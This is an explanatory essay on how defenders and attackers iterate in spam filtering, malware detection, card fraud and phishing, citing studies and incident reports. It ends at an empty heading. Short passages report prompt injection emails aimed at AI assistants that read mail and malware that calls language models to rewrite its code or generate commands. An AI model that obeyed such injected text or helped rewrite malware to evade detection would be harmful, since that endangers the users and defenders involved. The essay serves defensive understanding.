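A wrongly deleted email is harder to put right than a wrongful game ban because the recipient may never learn that anyone sent it. Game companies can undo most of their mistakes. When Valve wrongly banned over 12,000 players of one game, it lifted the bans and gave each player a free game, according to Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*. It reversed a smaller set of wrongful bans in January 2026, according to PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026).

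### Early email filters and the spammer's reply

By 2004 the standard email filter was naive Bayes, which treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. It scores each word by the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, then adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. These filters worked well at first, but spammers then learned to add words that are common in legitimate mail, which lower the total.

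Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which every change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, who looks for the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that gets the message through. When a message looks legitimate, their improved filter works out which spam messages a spammer could have disguised to produce it, and counts the probability of those originals as evidence of spam.

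They tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The figures below come from the runs that penalised blocking a legitimate message 10 times as heavily as missing a spam message.

| Spammer's changes | Spam missed by the ordinary filter (of 481) | Spam missed by the improved filter (of 481) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Up to 20 added words | 481 | 93 |
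| Up to 20 words replaced by synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Every spam message with 20 added words got past the ordinary filter. The improved filter missed about as many as the ordinary one had missed before the spammer changed anything, and it blocked no legitimate email. It did less well when the spammer used synonyms, but still much better than the ordinary filter.

These results overstate the defender's advantage, because the improved filter was designed with exact knowledge of the spammer's penalty for each change and of how the spammer would choose between changes, while the spammer still assumed that the filter was the ordinary one. The spammer also had perfect knowledge of that ordinary filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called such perfect knowledge unrealistic, but showed that an attacker can learn enough about some simple filters to get past them.

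Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with both sides adapting. The improved filter beat the ordinary one in every round, but when spammers could add words, the filter's score kept alternating between two values. The spammer added a group of words typical of legitimate email, the filter learned to associate them with spam, and the spammer dropped them. Once the words stopped appearing in spam, the filter again treated them as signs of legitimate email, and the spammer could add them again.

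Shorter rounds would have made this alternation faster without raising the filter's average score. A filter that could still detect the trick from two rounds earlier might have avoided the alternation. Real filters can also lose the ability to detect old tricks, or their replacements may never have been trained to detect them. *ИИ-фильтр почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых* (Antipov, July 2026) reported that an AI email filter had failed to stop text salting, a message-padding trick that spammers used in the 2000s.

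### Email after language models

Rewording was already the easiest change for a spammer to make, and language models have made it easier. Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda to measure how much spammers use these models. They trained detectors to recognise AI-written text and examined unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025 (Barracuda, *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, 2025).

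By April 2025, language models had written at least 51% of the spam in the collection. For business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier to get a payment, the figure was at least 14%. Attackers used the models to polish their emails and produce many versions of the same message. Hao, the study's lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails and had not changed their strategies. The collection contained only unwanted mail, so these percentages don't show whether AI-written spam gets past filters more often.

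By late 2026, criminals could buy a product that automated the whole Mutate phase. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $6,000 kit that tests scam emails against spam filters and automatically rewrites the blocked ones until they get through. Over 10,000 rewrites, its price adds 60 cents to the cost of each. A defender gains little by blocking each version sooner, because the kit has the next one ready almost immediately.

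Hiding the response also works less well in email. Facebook could show a phisher a false view of the phisher's own account, but anyone can open an ordinary mailbox, send it a test message and see whether the message reaches the inbox. To fool an attacker who does this, the email provider would have to recognise the test mailbox.

Language models also reduce the cost of personalised attacks. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested such attacks on 7,700 people, using software that searched the web for information about each person and wrote an email to match. Almost three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing, and personalising each message cost very little. If every recipient gets a different email, a provider also benefits less from seeing millions of mailboxes, because it has fewer copies to compare.

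Filters should still rely on features that are hard for attackers to change, but fewer features now are. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) reports the view of Proofpoint, an email security company, that AI is removing familiar signs of phishing and that filters should look at a message's intent. Proofpoint sells such a filter, so it has an interest in this conclusion. There is still good reason to agree, because a scammer who changes every word of a message still has to get the reader to pay, log in or open something.

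### Contained, but not beaten

Defenders' record against spam looks much more like containment than victory. Facebook stopped individual attacks but kept facing similar ones, and spammers learned to get past the naive Bayes filters that had at first held them back.

Based on Riot's figures, cheating seems to stay contained only while the defender keeps working. Over the 2024–25 holidays, the company stopped releasing updates, including new ways of detecting cheats. Koskinas reports that the rise in the share of ranked Valorant games with a cheater coincided almost exactly with this pause, and that the share briefly reached 10% in Brazil. Once updates resumed, it fell below 1% worldwide. People also have more time to play and cheat during holidays, which may explain part of the rise, but the timing is strong evidence that regular updates were holding cheating down.

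An engineer on Facebook's spam team, looking back on 2011, wrote that attacks usually began on Friday nights, when fewer staff were at work, and that attackers sometimes reacted to a new defence within hours. A defender's average response time can be misleading, because attackers choose the hours when the response is slowest.

Published blocking rates can mislead in a similar way, because spammers decide how much to send. If a filter blocks 99% of a billion spam messages, 10 million get through. If it improves to 99.9% and spammers respond by sending 20 billion, 20 million get through, so users receive twice as much spam even though the share that gets through has fallen by a factor of ten.

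Defences also push attackers towards other methods, which helps if those methods are harder or more expensive. One attack on Facebook tricked people into pasting harmful code into their own browsers. After Facebook learned to block it, the attackers switched to harmful browser extensions, which they had to persuade each victim to install. In North America, cheaters in the game Valorant have moved to special hardware that can cost more than $1,000. In South Korea, where playing requires a national identity number, a banned cheater has to buy a new identity.

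In email, by contrast, attackers' costs are falling, and some defenders now use more than filters to raise them. Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026) reported that Google sued a suspected Chinese cybercrime group in June 2026, accusing it of using AI, including Google's own Gemini, to help create spam messages. A successful lawsuit could cost the group far more than a blocked message does.

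Attackers now also target the AI assistants that read people's mail. Touil (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that Microsoft's email filter caught almost 10,000 prompt injection attempts in four weeks, and that Microsoft now quarantines such messages as phishing. Microsoft can make that change centrally for all its customers, but the filter now has to recognise text that might mislead a machine as well as text that might mislead a person.

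## Malware detection

When an email provider changes the filter on its servers, the change applies to every mailbox at once. Antivirus software runs on customers' computers, so for a long time each improvement protected only the computers that had received it. Vendors have since moved part of the work to their own servers, which removes much of that delay. Meanwhile, malware authors now generate new versions automatically.

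### From fingerprints to cloud lookups

The oldest detection method relies on signatures, which are fingerprints of known malicious files. The simplest kind is a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes completely if a single byte of the file changes. An antivirus vendor obtains a copy of the malware, confirms that it is harmful and sends the signature to its customers. Matching a hash takes almost no time and almost never causes a false positive, but it can't protect customers who receive the malware before the signature.

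A learned classifier can block a file that nobody has analysed. The vendor trains it on large collections of malicious and harmless files, and it scores each new file on features such as size, structure and the system functions it calls. If an attacker's new version of a malicious program closely resembles older malware, the response time is effectively zero, because the classifier is already on the machine. Otherwise, the vendor has to collect examples, retrain the classifier and distribute it again.

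Cloud lookups shorten the distribution step. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) explains that when the software on a computer can't tell whether a file is malicious, it sends a description of the file to Microsoft's servers, which return a verdict within milliseconds. Microsoft can therefore update the models on those servers centrally, without sending an update to each computer. In early 2018 the servers ran about 30 models side by side, most of them updated daily, according to Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018).

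### Fourteen minutes of Bad Rabbit

Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes the first minutes of an outbreak of ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. At 11:17 on 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded what looked like an update for Flash, a browser add-on. Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software, flagged the file as suspicious and queried its cloud service. The models there also rated the file suspicious, but not with enough confidence to block it from a description alone. The service then sent a command to the computer to lock the file and upload a copy.

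Within seconds, a neural network estimated an 81.6% probability that the copy was malware. To limit false positives, Microsoft by default blocked only files rated at 90% or higher, so the computer let the program run. Eight more customers fell victim in the next few minutes. Meanwhile, Microsoft's servers ran the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine, and recorded the changes it made. A network that also used these observations estimated the probability at 90.7%, which was over the threshold. When a tenth customer downloaded the file at 11:31, the service blocked it, and from then on it could identify the file by its hash alone.

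The Attack and Detect phases together took 14 minutes, a small part of any campaign that lasts for hours. But ransomware does its damage the first time it runs, so the quick response did not help the first nine victims.

A lower threshold would have helped them more. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a 90% threshold treats blocking a harmless program as nine times as bad as letting malware run (0.9 ÷ 0.1). At a score of 81.6%, blocking was the better choice if the true ratio was below about 4.4 (0.816 ÷ 0.184). That seems plausible for ransomware, though a single default also has to cover much milder threats. Microsoft let organisations choose a lower threshold and said this could have protected the first victim. Organisations could also give the service more time to decide about a new file, but this delays some harmless programs.

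In an outbreak that went better for the defender, a new version of the Emotet malware reached its first target, in North Carolina, at 12:46 a.m. on 3 February 2018, and tried to attack more than a thousand others in the next half hour. Microsoft reports that Defender protected all of them. A model already on the customers' computers flagged the file as malicious from its behaviour in a brief simulated run, and at least nine of the cloud models classified it the same way. The defender didn't have to iterate during the attack, because models trained earlier could already detect the new version.

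A month later, Defender blocked more than 80,000 instances of several new variants of Dofoil, malware that installs other malware. SecurityWeek reported over 400,000 more in the following 12 hours. Microsoft says a new channel also helped it push protection directly to customers' computers within 15 minutes of identifying the outbreak.

Microsoft picked these cases and sells the product, so they show that a fast response can work, but not how often it does. eSentire's *Threat Dissection Anatomy of an Emotet Outbreak* describes a much worse result in one organisation's network, where three variants of Emotet appeared within 12 hours and infected about 40 machines. The antivirus software failed to stop the spread. eSentire sells security monitoring, so it too has a reason to pick a case that suits it, in this instance one where antivirus failed.

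### Why faster signatures bring little

Malware authors can wrap a program in an outer layer that changes the file's contents but not what the program does. Software does this repacking automatically, so making a new file with its own hash takes almost no effort.

Suppose a campaign sends out a single file at a steady rate for 24 hours, and the vendor's signature reaches customers after 2 hours. The signature protects 22/24 of the targets, or 92%. If the attacker switches to a new file every hour, each file is out of use before its signature arrives, and the share protected falls to zero. The vendor can protect half the targets by cutting its response time to 30 minutes, but if the attacker then switches every 30 minutes, the share falls to zero again. The vendor had to respond four times as fast, while the attacker only had to change a setting. These invented figures illustrate the earlier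 profit formula when the variant cost is close to zero.

Malware is harder to disguise from detectors that monitor its behaviour. Ransomware has to open and encrypt its victims' files however its author packs it. If a detector reacts to that activity, the author has to change how the program works, because repacking it won't be enough.

Behaviour takes longer to observe, though. Bad Rabbit had to run in the sandbox before the second network had data on its behaviour, and by then it had nine victims. Facebook accepted a similar delay for its day-old features. Microsoft addressed the delay by layering its checks, so that quick ones deal with most files and slow ones handle the rest. An attacker who gets past the quick checks can still gain a few minutes with each new version.

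Some defences avoid this race because they don't need to recognise malware. Microsoft recommended a feature that stops unauthorised programs from changing files in protected folders. It also sold Windows 10 S, which ran only apps from Microsoft's store. Microsoft says this system was safe from Bad Rabbit, Emotet and Dofoil. Repacking malware doesn't get it past such a restriction, but customers couldn't run any software from outside the store.

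### How detectors age

A learned detector gets worse as malware and harmless software change. Researchers call this concept drift, and for years much of it did not show up in their tests. The standard demonstration is *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), which tested Android malware detectors on 129,728 apps, about a tenth of them malicious. Its data is now old, ending in 2016.

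The usual test mixed files of all dates and split them at random into a training set and a test set. A detector could then train on files newer than those it was tested on, and had usually seen a close relative of each malicious test file. *TESSERACT* required every training file to be older than every test file, malicious and harmless files to come from the same periods, and the test set to contain a realistic share of malware. The researchers trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from each month of 2015 and 2016.

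The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In the random test, one well-known detector scored 0.91 and another 0.83. With the files in date order, their averages over the two years were 0.58 and 0.32. A deep learning detector declined more slowly, with an average of 0.64.

Newer data shows the same decline over a longer period. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained detectors on the first two years. These are the results for the detector that did best in the first test:

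| Test period | F1 score | Malware missed | Harmless apps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 (months held back from training) | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The scores varied widely from year to year. The last two columns show that as the detector aged, it missed far more malware but raised fewer false alarms. Customers notice false alarms but often don't notice malware that gets through, so a vendor that relied on complaints could conclude that its detector was improving.

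Malware detectors can lose little accuracy over a few months. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files of six types, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. They trained a detector on 52 weeks of files and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. It caught 94.5% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files. Joyce and colleagues conclude that detectors of this kind resist several weeks of drift, and they attribute this to the detector's ability to recognise new versions of malware families in its training data.

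The detector did less well on 2,709 files from 75 families that were missing from its training data, although part of the drop in its score comes from how rare those files were in the test. The hardest test used 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, flagged when the files were first submitted. In the ordinary test, the detector rated a random harmless file as more suspicious than a random malicious one about 0.3% of the time. In the hardest test, it did so 4.6% of the time, about fifteen times as often.

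Even this test may be too easy. A file entered the set only if at least five products flagged it in a scan 30 days or more after the first. If every product still missed a piece of malware in that scan, Joyce and colleagues' method would have labelled it harmless.

These results suggest that retraining daily instead of monthly would help only modestly against new versions of familiar malware. New families and carefully hidden files reduce a detector's accuracy the most, and the defender can't train on them until someone has identified them as malicious.

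### What retraining buys and what the labels cost

Retraining requires labels, which take a lot of work to produce. *TESSERACT* retrained two detectors every month for two years, and repeated the test with labels for different shares of the new apps. For the smaller shares, it chose the apps the detector was least certain about, a method called active learning. The third column below is based on an estimate, cited in the paper, that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand.

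| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over two years | Days of work at 80 a day | F1, first detector | F1, second detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 45 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 90 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 225 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 900 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Nine days of labelling gave the first detector more than half of the improvement available from 900. Beyond 25%, more labels brought almost nothing.

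*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca et al., 2026) found much the same on newer Android apps and on 1.5 million Windows files. The researchers allowed each detector to flag 1% of harmless files by mistake. On the Windows files, a detector that was never retrained caught 57% of malware on average, while one retrained every month with all new files labelled caught 87%. When only 10% of new files were labelled, it caught about 85% if those files were well chosen and 79% if they were chosen at random. The Windows collection combines two sets of files chosen in different ways, so some of the decline without retraining may come from that difference rather than from changes in malware.

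Minnei and colleagues tested a detector that labelled new files itself, without analysts, and retrained only on the labels it was most confident about. On the Windows files, it caught only 47% to 52% of malware, less than with no retraining. The detector's mistakes went into its next training set, which reinforced them. Self-labelling did help when combined with a small number of human labels. Taking people out of the loop to speed it up is therefore risky, since faster retraining on wrong labels makes a detector worse sooner.

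Retraining on very small batches of human labels carries a milder version of the same risk. With only 1% of files labelled, some methods of choosing which files to label left the detector worse than not retraining it, because a few unusual examples can distort it. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes a similar trade-off for systems that retrain only when they detect drift, where checking smaller batches reveals a change sooner but makes the signal noisier.

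These experiments varied the number of labels and kept the timetable fixed. A simple calculation shows what a faster timetable could add. Suppose a detector's miss rate rises by d percentage points for each month since its newest training data, that reliable labels take L months to arrive, and that the vendor retrains every T months. Just after retraining, the newest data is L months old, and just before the next retraining it is L + T months old. On average, the extra miss rate is therefore:

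d × (L + T/2)

With a label delay of one month and monthly retraining, the extra miss rate is 1.5d. Weekly retraining cuts this by a quarter, to about 1.125d, but takes roughly four times as much computing and testing. Halving the label delay while still retraining monthly cuts the rate by a third, from 1.5d to d. The extra miss rate can't fall below dL, however often the vendor retrains.

Label delay can be long in practice. The easiest way to label a file is to wait and see how many antivirus products flag it. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 30 days, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite earlier work in which verdicts took about a year to settle. Some labels later turn out to be wrong. When Haque and colleagues checked old verdicts against newer ones, 5.2% of the 2017 apps previously labelled malware were now labelled harmless, though the figure was below 1% in most years.

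*When to Retrain* (2026), which studies machine learning in general, reports that retraining on a schedule is still the industry norm. It adds that research on retraining mostly ignores the time a new model takes to train and deploy, and that time adds to L in the formula. A vendor that saves effort by training only on recent files also risks a detector that no longer catches older malware, much as spam filters stopped catching old tricks.

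### Testing malware in private

Attackers also want to learn quickly without teaching the defender anything. VirusTotal is of little use for this because, as heise online's *Operation Endgame* points out, it keeps every uploaded file. Criminal services instead charge a fee to check a file against many antivirus products and promise not to share it.

Krebs on Security's *Virus Scanners for Virus Authors, Part II* (2010) described two services that scanned a customer's malware periodically and sent a message when another product began to detect it. Such an alert could shorten the Defense phase to almost nothing, without the attacker having to watch a campaign fail. Private testing can also let attackers complete much of the Mutate phase before launch, so the defender sees only the version that passed.

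On 27 May 2025, police in the United States, the Netherlands and Finland took down AVCheck, one of the largest of these services. In *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, announced the seizure of four domains and their server. Investigators had made undercover purchases to confirm what the sites were for, and court documents linked the sites to known ransomware groups. The operation also closed two services that repacked malware for customers. According to the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline*, officers also put up a fake login page to warn and deter AVCheck's users.

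The takedown removed a tool and probably made customers less willing to trust the next one, but there is little sign that it slowed attackers for long. eSentire's *Operation Endgame disrupts AVCheck, forces threat actors to seek alternatives* found that a rival service had advertised on a hacking forum on 14 May, less than two weeks before the seizure. Neither the police nor eSentire reported a change in how much malware got past antivirus products. The seizure was part of a longer police campaign against malware services, and Netherlands Police's *Operation Endgame* reports a further round that took two password-stealing programs, Amadey and StealC, offline.

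Vendors can make attackers' private testing less useful without help from the police, by running some of their detection models in the cloud. Microsoft argued in 2018 that an attacker can install the antivirus software on a spare computer and test against it unseen, but has to contact Microsoft's servers to test against the cloud models. The attacker therefore can't test against the whole system in secret. Cloud lookups give the defender better feedback as well as more speed, and make some of the attacker's feedback less useful.

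### Malware that calls a language model

Repacking changes only a program's wrapper, whereas a language model could rewrite the program itself. In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group described PROMPTFLUX, malware designed to rewrite its own code using the Gemini model. One variant was designed to do this every hour. The malware was still experimental, and Google found no evidence that it could compromise a victim's machine.

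Google found that a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence had used PROMPTSTEAL, malware that calls a language model, in attacks on targets in Ukraine. The malware used the model to generate commands for collecting information, but it did not rewrite itself. PromptLock, which the security company ESET presented in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware, turned out to be a research prototype from New York University.

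In these 2025 reports, the only malware that could rewrite itself was experimental. Even a finished version of PROMPTFLUX would gain little against signatures, because ordinary repacking already produces new files with almost no effort. Language models would matter more if they made it easy to change how malware behaves, since behaviour detectors depend on that being hard. A malware author could use a model for this before release, and the finished file might show no trace of it. Counting malware that contacts a model while it runs is therefore a poor measure of how much AI has reduced the effort of making new variants.

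Calling a commercial model during an attack also gives the defender new opportunities, because the traffic may stand out on a network and the model's provider can close the attacker's account, as Google did with those behind PROMPTFLUX. PromptLock used an open-weight model, so it had no provider account that could be closed.

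## Payment fraud and phishing sites

Antivirus vendors wait for labels because at first nobody knows whether a new file is harmful. Cardholders know what they bought, so they could identify a fraudulent payment immediately. But a bank can't phone every customer about every purchase, and many customers don't read their statements for weeks. The bank has to judge each payment almost instantly, and often learns much later whether it was right.

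### From the terminal to the investigator

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a five-layer system based on one used daily by a company they worked with. In the first layer, the terminal checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active, and has to answer within milliseconds. In the second, simple rules refuse payments that look clearly fraudulent. Both layers act before the payment is approved, so they have to be quick and must rarely refuse an honest customer.

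The other layers work after the payment is approved. A second set of rules and a learned classifier compare the payment with the card's history, such as its usual spending and the location of its last purchase, and score how suspicious it looks. The most suspicious payments go to human investigators, who phone the cardholder and block the card if the payment was fraud.

The classifier's labels therefore come from two sources. Investigators label payments soon after they are made, but only for the few cards they have time to check. For all other payments, the bank waits for customers to dispute charges. If no one disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the bank labels it legitimate, so a fraud that nobody notices enters the training data with the wrong label.

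*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long defrauded cards in a real system went unblocked. Only 1% were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. More than 90% of the cards were used again within a day of the first fraud, so a system that re-examined a payment in light of later ones could catch some of these cards sooner.

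### Fresh labels, old labels and selected labels

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how useful the two kinds of label are. Their data covered more than 75 million online purchases by European cardholders from 2013 to 2015, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after a fixed delay. The table gives the average number of those 100 cards that were fraudulent.

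| Labels used for training | 7-day delay, 2013 | 7-day delay, 2014–15 | 15-day delay, 2013 | 15-day delay, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old labels, never retrained | not reported | not reported | 20 | 23 |
| Delayed labels, retrained daily | 21 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Delayed and investigators' labels mixed together | 22 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Every label with no delay (impossible in practice) | 25 | 30 | 27 | 31 |
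| Investigators' labels only | 32 | 32 | 35 | 36 |
| One classifier for each kind of label, scores averaged | 35 | 37 | 38 | 38 |

The tests with a 15-day delay also used more days of training data, so comparing the two delays means little, and comparisons within a column are more useful. In the 2014–15 data, a classifier retrained daily for almost ten months on labels 15 days old found about one more fraudulent card a day than one that never changed. With the same amount of training data and no delay, the number of fraudulent cards found a day rose from 24 to 31. Retraining was worth doing, but most of its benefit depended on labels the bank didn't yet have.

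More surprisingly, a classifier trained on the investigators' few labels did better than one trained on immediate labels for every payment. The investigators' labels come from payments that already looked like fraud, so they train the classifier to tell the most suspicious cases apart, which determines whom the investigators call. Mixing them with millions of delayed labels lost this advantage.

The investigators' labels cover only payments that already look suspicious, though. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured how well each classifier ranked all payments, the one trained only on these labels came last. In the 2014–15 data, it scored a random fraud above a random honest payment 87% of the time, compared with 96% for the classifier trained on every label. A new kind of fraud that looks ordinary never reaches an investigator, and the bank learns of it only when customers complain. Malware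 researchers could choose to label the files their detector was least sure about, but an investigator who did the same with payments would have to leave a likelier fraud unchecked.

Refused payments cause a related problem, because the bank never finds out whether the customer would have disputed them. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this from delay alone. The bank's estimate of its own accuracy is merely out of date if labels arrive late for reasons unrelated to the classifier's decisions or to the label itself, but it is biased if those decisions determine which labels the bank ever gets. The bank could let a few suspicious payments through at random to check, as Facebook did with a small group of its users, but it would have to pay for any that were fraudulent.

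### Why nightly retraining is not a daily loop

Suppose that fraudsters start using a new method on 1 March, that labels take 15 days to arrive and that the bank retrains its classifier every night. The labels for 1 March arrive on 16 March, so the bank starts using a classifier trained on examples of the new method on 17 March, after the method has worked for 16 days.

As with malware detectors, getting labels sooner helps more than retraining more often. Retraining a fraud classifier nightly instead of weekly shortens the delay before it is trained on new fraud by three days on average, while getting labels after 5 days instead of 15 shortens it by ten. If fraudsters switch methods every two weeks, a bank whose labels take 15 days to arrive will never use a classifier trained on the current method, even if it retrains every night.

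Investigators can give the classifier an early example of the new method. If one of the 100 cards they check on 1 March was hit by it, the classifier can start learning from that case the next day. One example may not be enough to recognise the method, but it arrives two weeks before the others.

Fraudsters face no such delay when they try a stolen card number. They learn within seconds whether the payment went through, and can then change the amount, the shop or the card. But that result reflects only the checks made before approval. If the classifier flags a payment that the bank has already approved, the fraudster finds out when the card stops working, perhaps hours later, and can't easily tell which purchase was flagged. Scoring after approval therefore hides the classifier's decision in much the same way as Riot's delayed bans, but it lets the first payment through.

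### The first nine hours of a phishing site

Many stolen passwords and card numbers come from phishing sites, which imitate a bank or another trusted company. Browsers defend against them with blocklists of known phishing addresses. The largest, Google Safe Browsing, protects users of Chrome, Safari and Firefox. A blocklist can warn many people at once, but only after someone has found the site.

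In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked with a financial company that phishers often imitated to observe victims' visits to phishing pages. Many phishing pages load logos or scripts from the company they imitate, and some send victims on to the real website afterwards. In both cases the victim's browser contacts the company's servers and reveals the address of the phishing page. The researchers analysed a year of these requests, from October 2018 to September 2019. The data included 404,628 phishing addresses, and 4.8 million of the requests came from visitors the company could recognise.

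The timeline is based on visitors whose accounts later had a break-in or a fraudulent payment. Its times are averages, counted from when the site appeared in a feed of known phishing addresses.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 h 42 min before detection | First visit, probably the attacker testing the site |
| 8 h 44 min before | First victim |
| Detection | 63% of victims have already visited |
| 1 hour after | Browser warnings have cut the attack's effectiveness to 72% of its earlier level |
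| 2 hours after | 44% |
| 7 hours after | Below 10% |
| 12 h 26 min after | Last victim |

If the remaining 37% of victims had arrived evenly over the last 12 hours, about 84% of all victims would have visited before the warnings reached full strength. The true share is probably higher, since the warnings were already turning people away. Instant warnings after detection could have protected at most 37% of victims. As in the phishing attack on Facebook, the defender had more to gain from detecting the attack sooner than from issuing warnings faster.

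Members of the public first reported a phishing campaign an average of 9.6 hours after its first email. Because of this delay, Oest and colleagues recommend treating public reports as a secondary source.

Defenders can still prevent a loss after a password is stolen. At least 7.4% of the recognised visitors later suffered a fraudulent payment, on average 5.2 days after visiting the phishing site, although the fastest thefts took less than an hour. The company could see each visit as it happened and secure the account before the thief used it. It protected tens of thousands of accounts this way during the study and then adopted the system permanently.

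A few campaigns were far more successful than the average. The largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of victims, and one campaign ran for 259 days on a single hacked domain. When the researchers reported such sites, the attackers had often moved to another address on the same server by the time the reported address was blocklisted. The sites also showed a harmless page when a visitor looked like security software, in several cases a false notice that the host had suspended the site. This was meant to make defenders think the attack had stopped, just as Facebook had hidden its response to make phishers think their attack was still working.

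These results come from one company's customers. The method can't detect phishing sites that never contact the company's servers, and it covered 39% of the web hosts known to be phishing those customers.

### Whether the window has narrowed

Chrome has almost eliminated the delay between Google listing a site as unsafe and the browser recognising it. Until 2024, Chrome's standard protection checked addresses against a list on the user's device, which it updated every 30 to 60 minutes. Google (2024) reported that most unsafe sites existed for less than 10 minutes, so many had gone before the update arrived. Chrome now checks a list on Google's servers, a change the company expected to block 25% more phishing attempts, according to SecurityWeek. In standard mode, the check still recognises only sites that Google has already confirmed as unsafe.

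There is less evidence that defenders are getting better at finding phishing sites. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, took 286,237 phishing addresses from an industry clearing house and revisited each one every 30 minutes until it went offline. Half were offline within 5.5 hours of being listed, but a long-lived minority raised the average to 54 hours. Google Safe Browsing detected only 18.4% of the addresses, with a median delay of 5.8 hours and a mean of 4.5 days.

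Lee and colleagues also report that 84% of sites had gone offline before Safe Browsing detected them. That comparison appears to use the mean detection delay, which some very late detections inflate, so it probably makes Safe Browsing look slower than it usually was. Safe Browsing's low coverage is harder to attribute to the choice of measure.

The sites in this study lasted much longer than Google's 10 minutes. One likely reason is that a site enters the clearing house's list only if it survives long enough for someone to report it. Lee and colleagues also measured each site's lifespan from its listing and treated the time before that as minimal, although they cite Oest and colleagues, who had found a gap of nearly nine hours between the first victim and detection.

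Other researchers measure detection time from an earlier point, the domain's registration. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found a median of 16.3 days for malicious domains and 1.4 days for domains imitating the US Postal Service, whether malicious or hacked. A phisher can register a domain well before using it, so these figures overstate how long victims were exposed.

In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system on a live stream of web addresses for 28 days in October 2026. It found 4,042 new scam sites, and at least 71% of them were missing from all four blocklists the researchers checked. Many were fake shops or investment platforms that ask for money instead of a password, so blocklists built around password theft may not be designed to find them.

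None of these newer studies measures the time from first victim to detection, so they can't show whether the nine hours have shrunk. But they found that many sites never reach the list, so distributing it faster still leaves a large gap. AI could help close that gap. ReDence explores a site, checks its claims against outside sources and writes up the evidence, and in tests it was right more than 96% of the time. Staff at twelve domain providers said its reports helped them confirm cases more efficiently, which would reduce the label delay.

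### Slowing the payment down

Banks can also hold payments to give their existing fraud detection more time. An attack that at first goes undetected earns nothing if the bank discovers the fraud before releasing the payment.

Most British bank transfers arrive within seconds. The law allowed longer, but the money usually had to reach the other account by the end of the next business day, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's impact assessments. This left banks little time to investigate suspicious payments.

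Since 30 October 2024, new regulations have allowed UK banks to hold a payment for up to three further days if, by the end of the first day after the order, they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. According to Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024), the delay must be no longer than the bank needs to decide whether to make the payment. The FCA, which regulates British financial firms, puts the maximum at four business days in all. The UK government's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* explains that the extra time is meant to let banks contact the customer or other people involved.

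A hold is a milder mistake than a refusal, so a bank can act on weaker evidence. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, A the amount, s the chance that a hold uncovers the fraud, and h what an honest customer loses by waiting. Ignoring the cost of the investigation, holding the payment is worthwhile if:

p × A × s > (1 − p) × h

If a £2,000 payment has a 5% chance of being fraudulent and a hold uncovers half of all frauds, holding the payment prevents an average loss of £50. The bank should hold it if waiting costs an honest customer less than about £53. The cost of waiting is probably below that for most purchases, but a delay could cost someone buying a house far more.

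The rules still require the bank to act quickly at the start, because it needs a reason for suspicion before the money leaves. A hold also works only if it changes someone's mind or turns up new evidence. The bank has to tell the customer about the delay, and a customer who trusts the scammer may pass this on and be coached on how to answer the bank's questions.

There appear to be no published figures on how many payments banks have held under the rules or how much fraud this has stopped, so the case for the delays still rests on the reasoning above.

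### Payments that can and can't be undone

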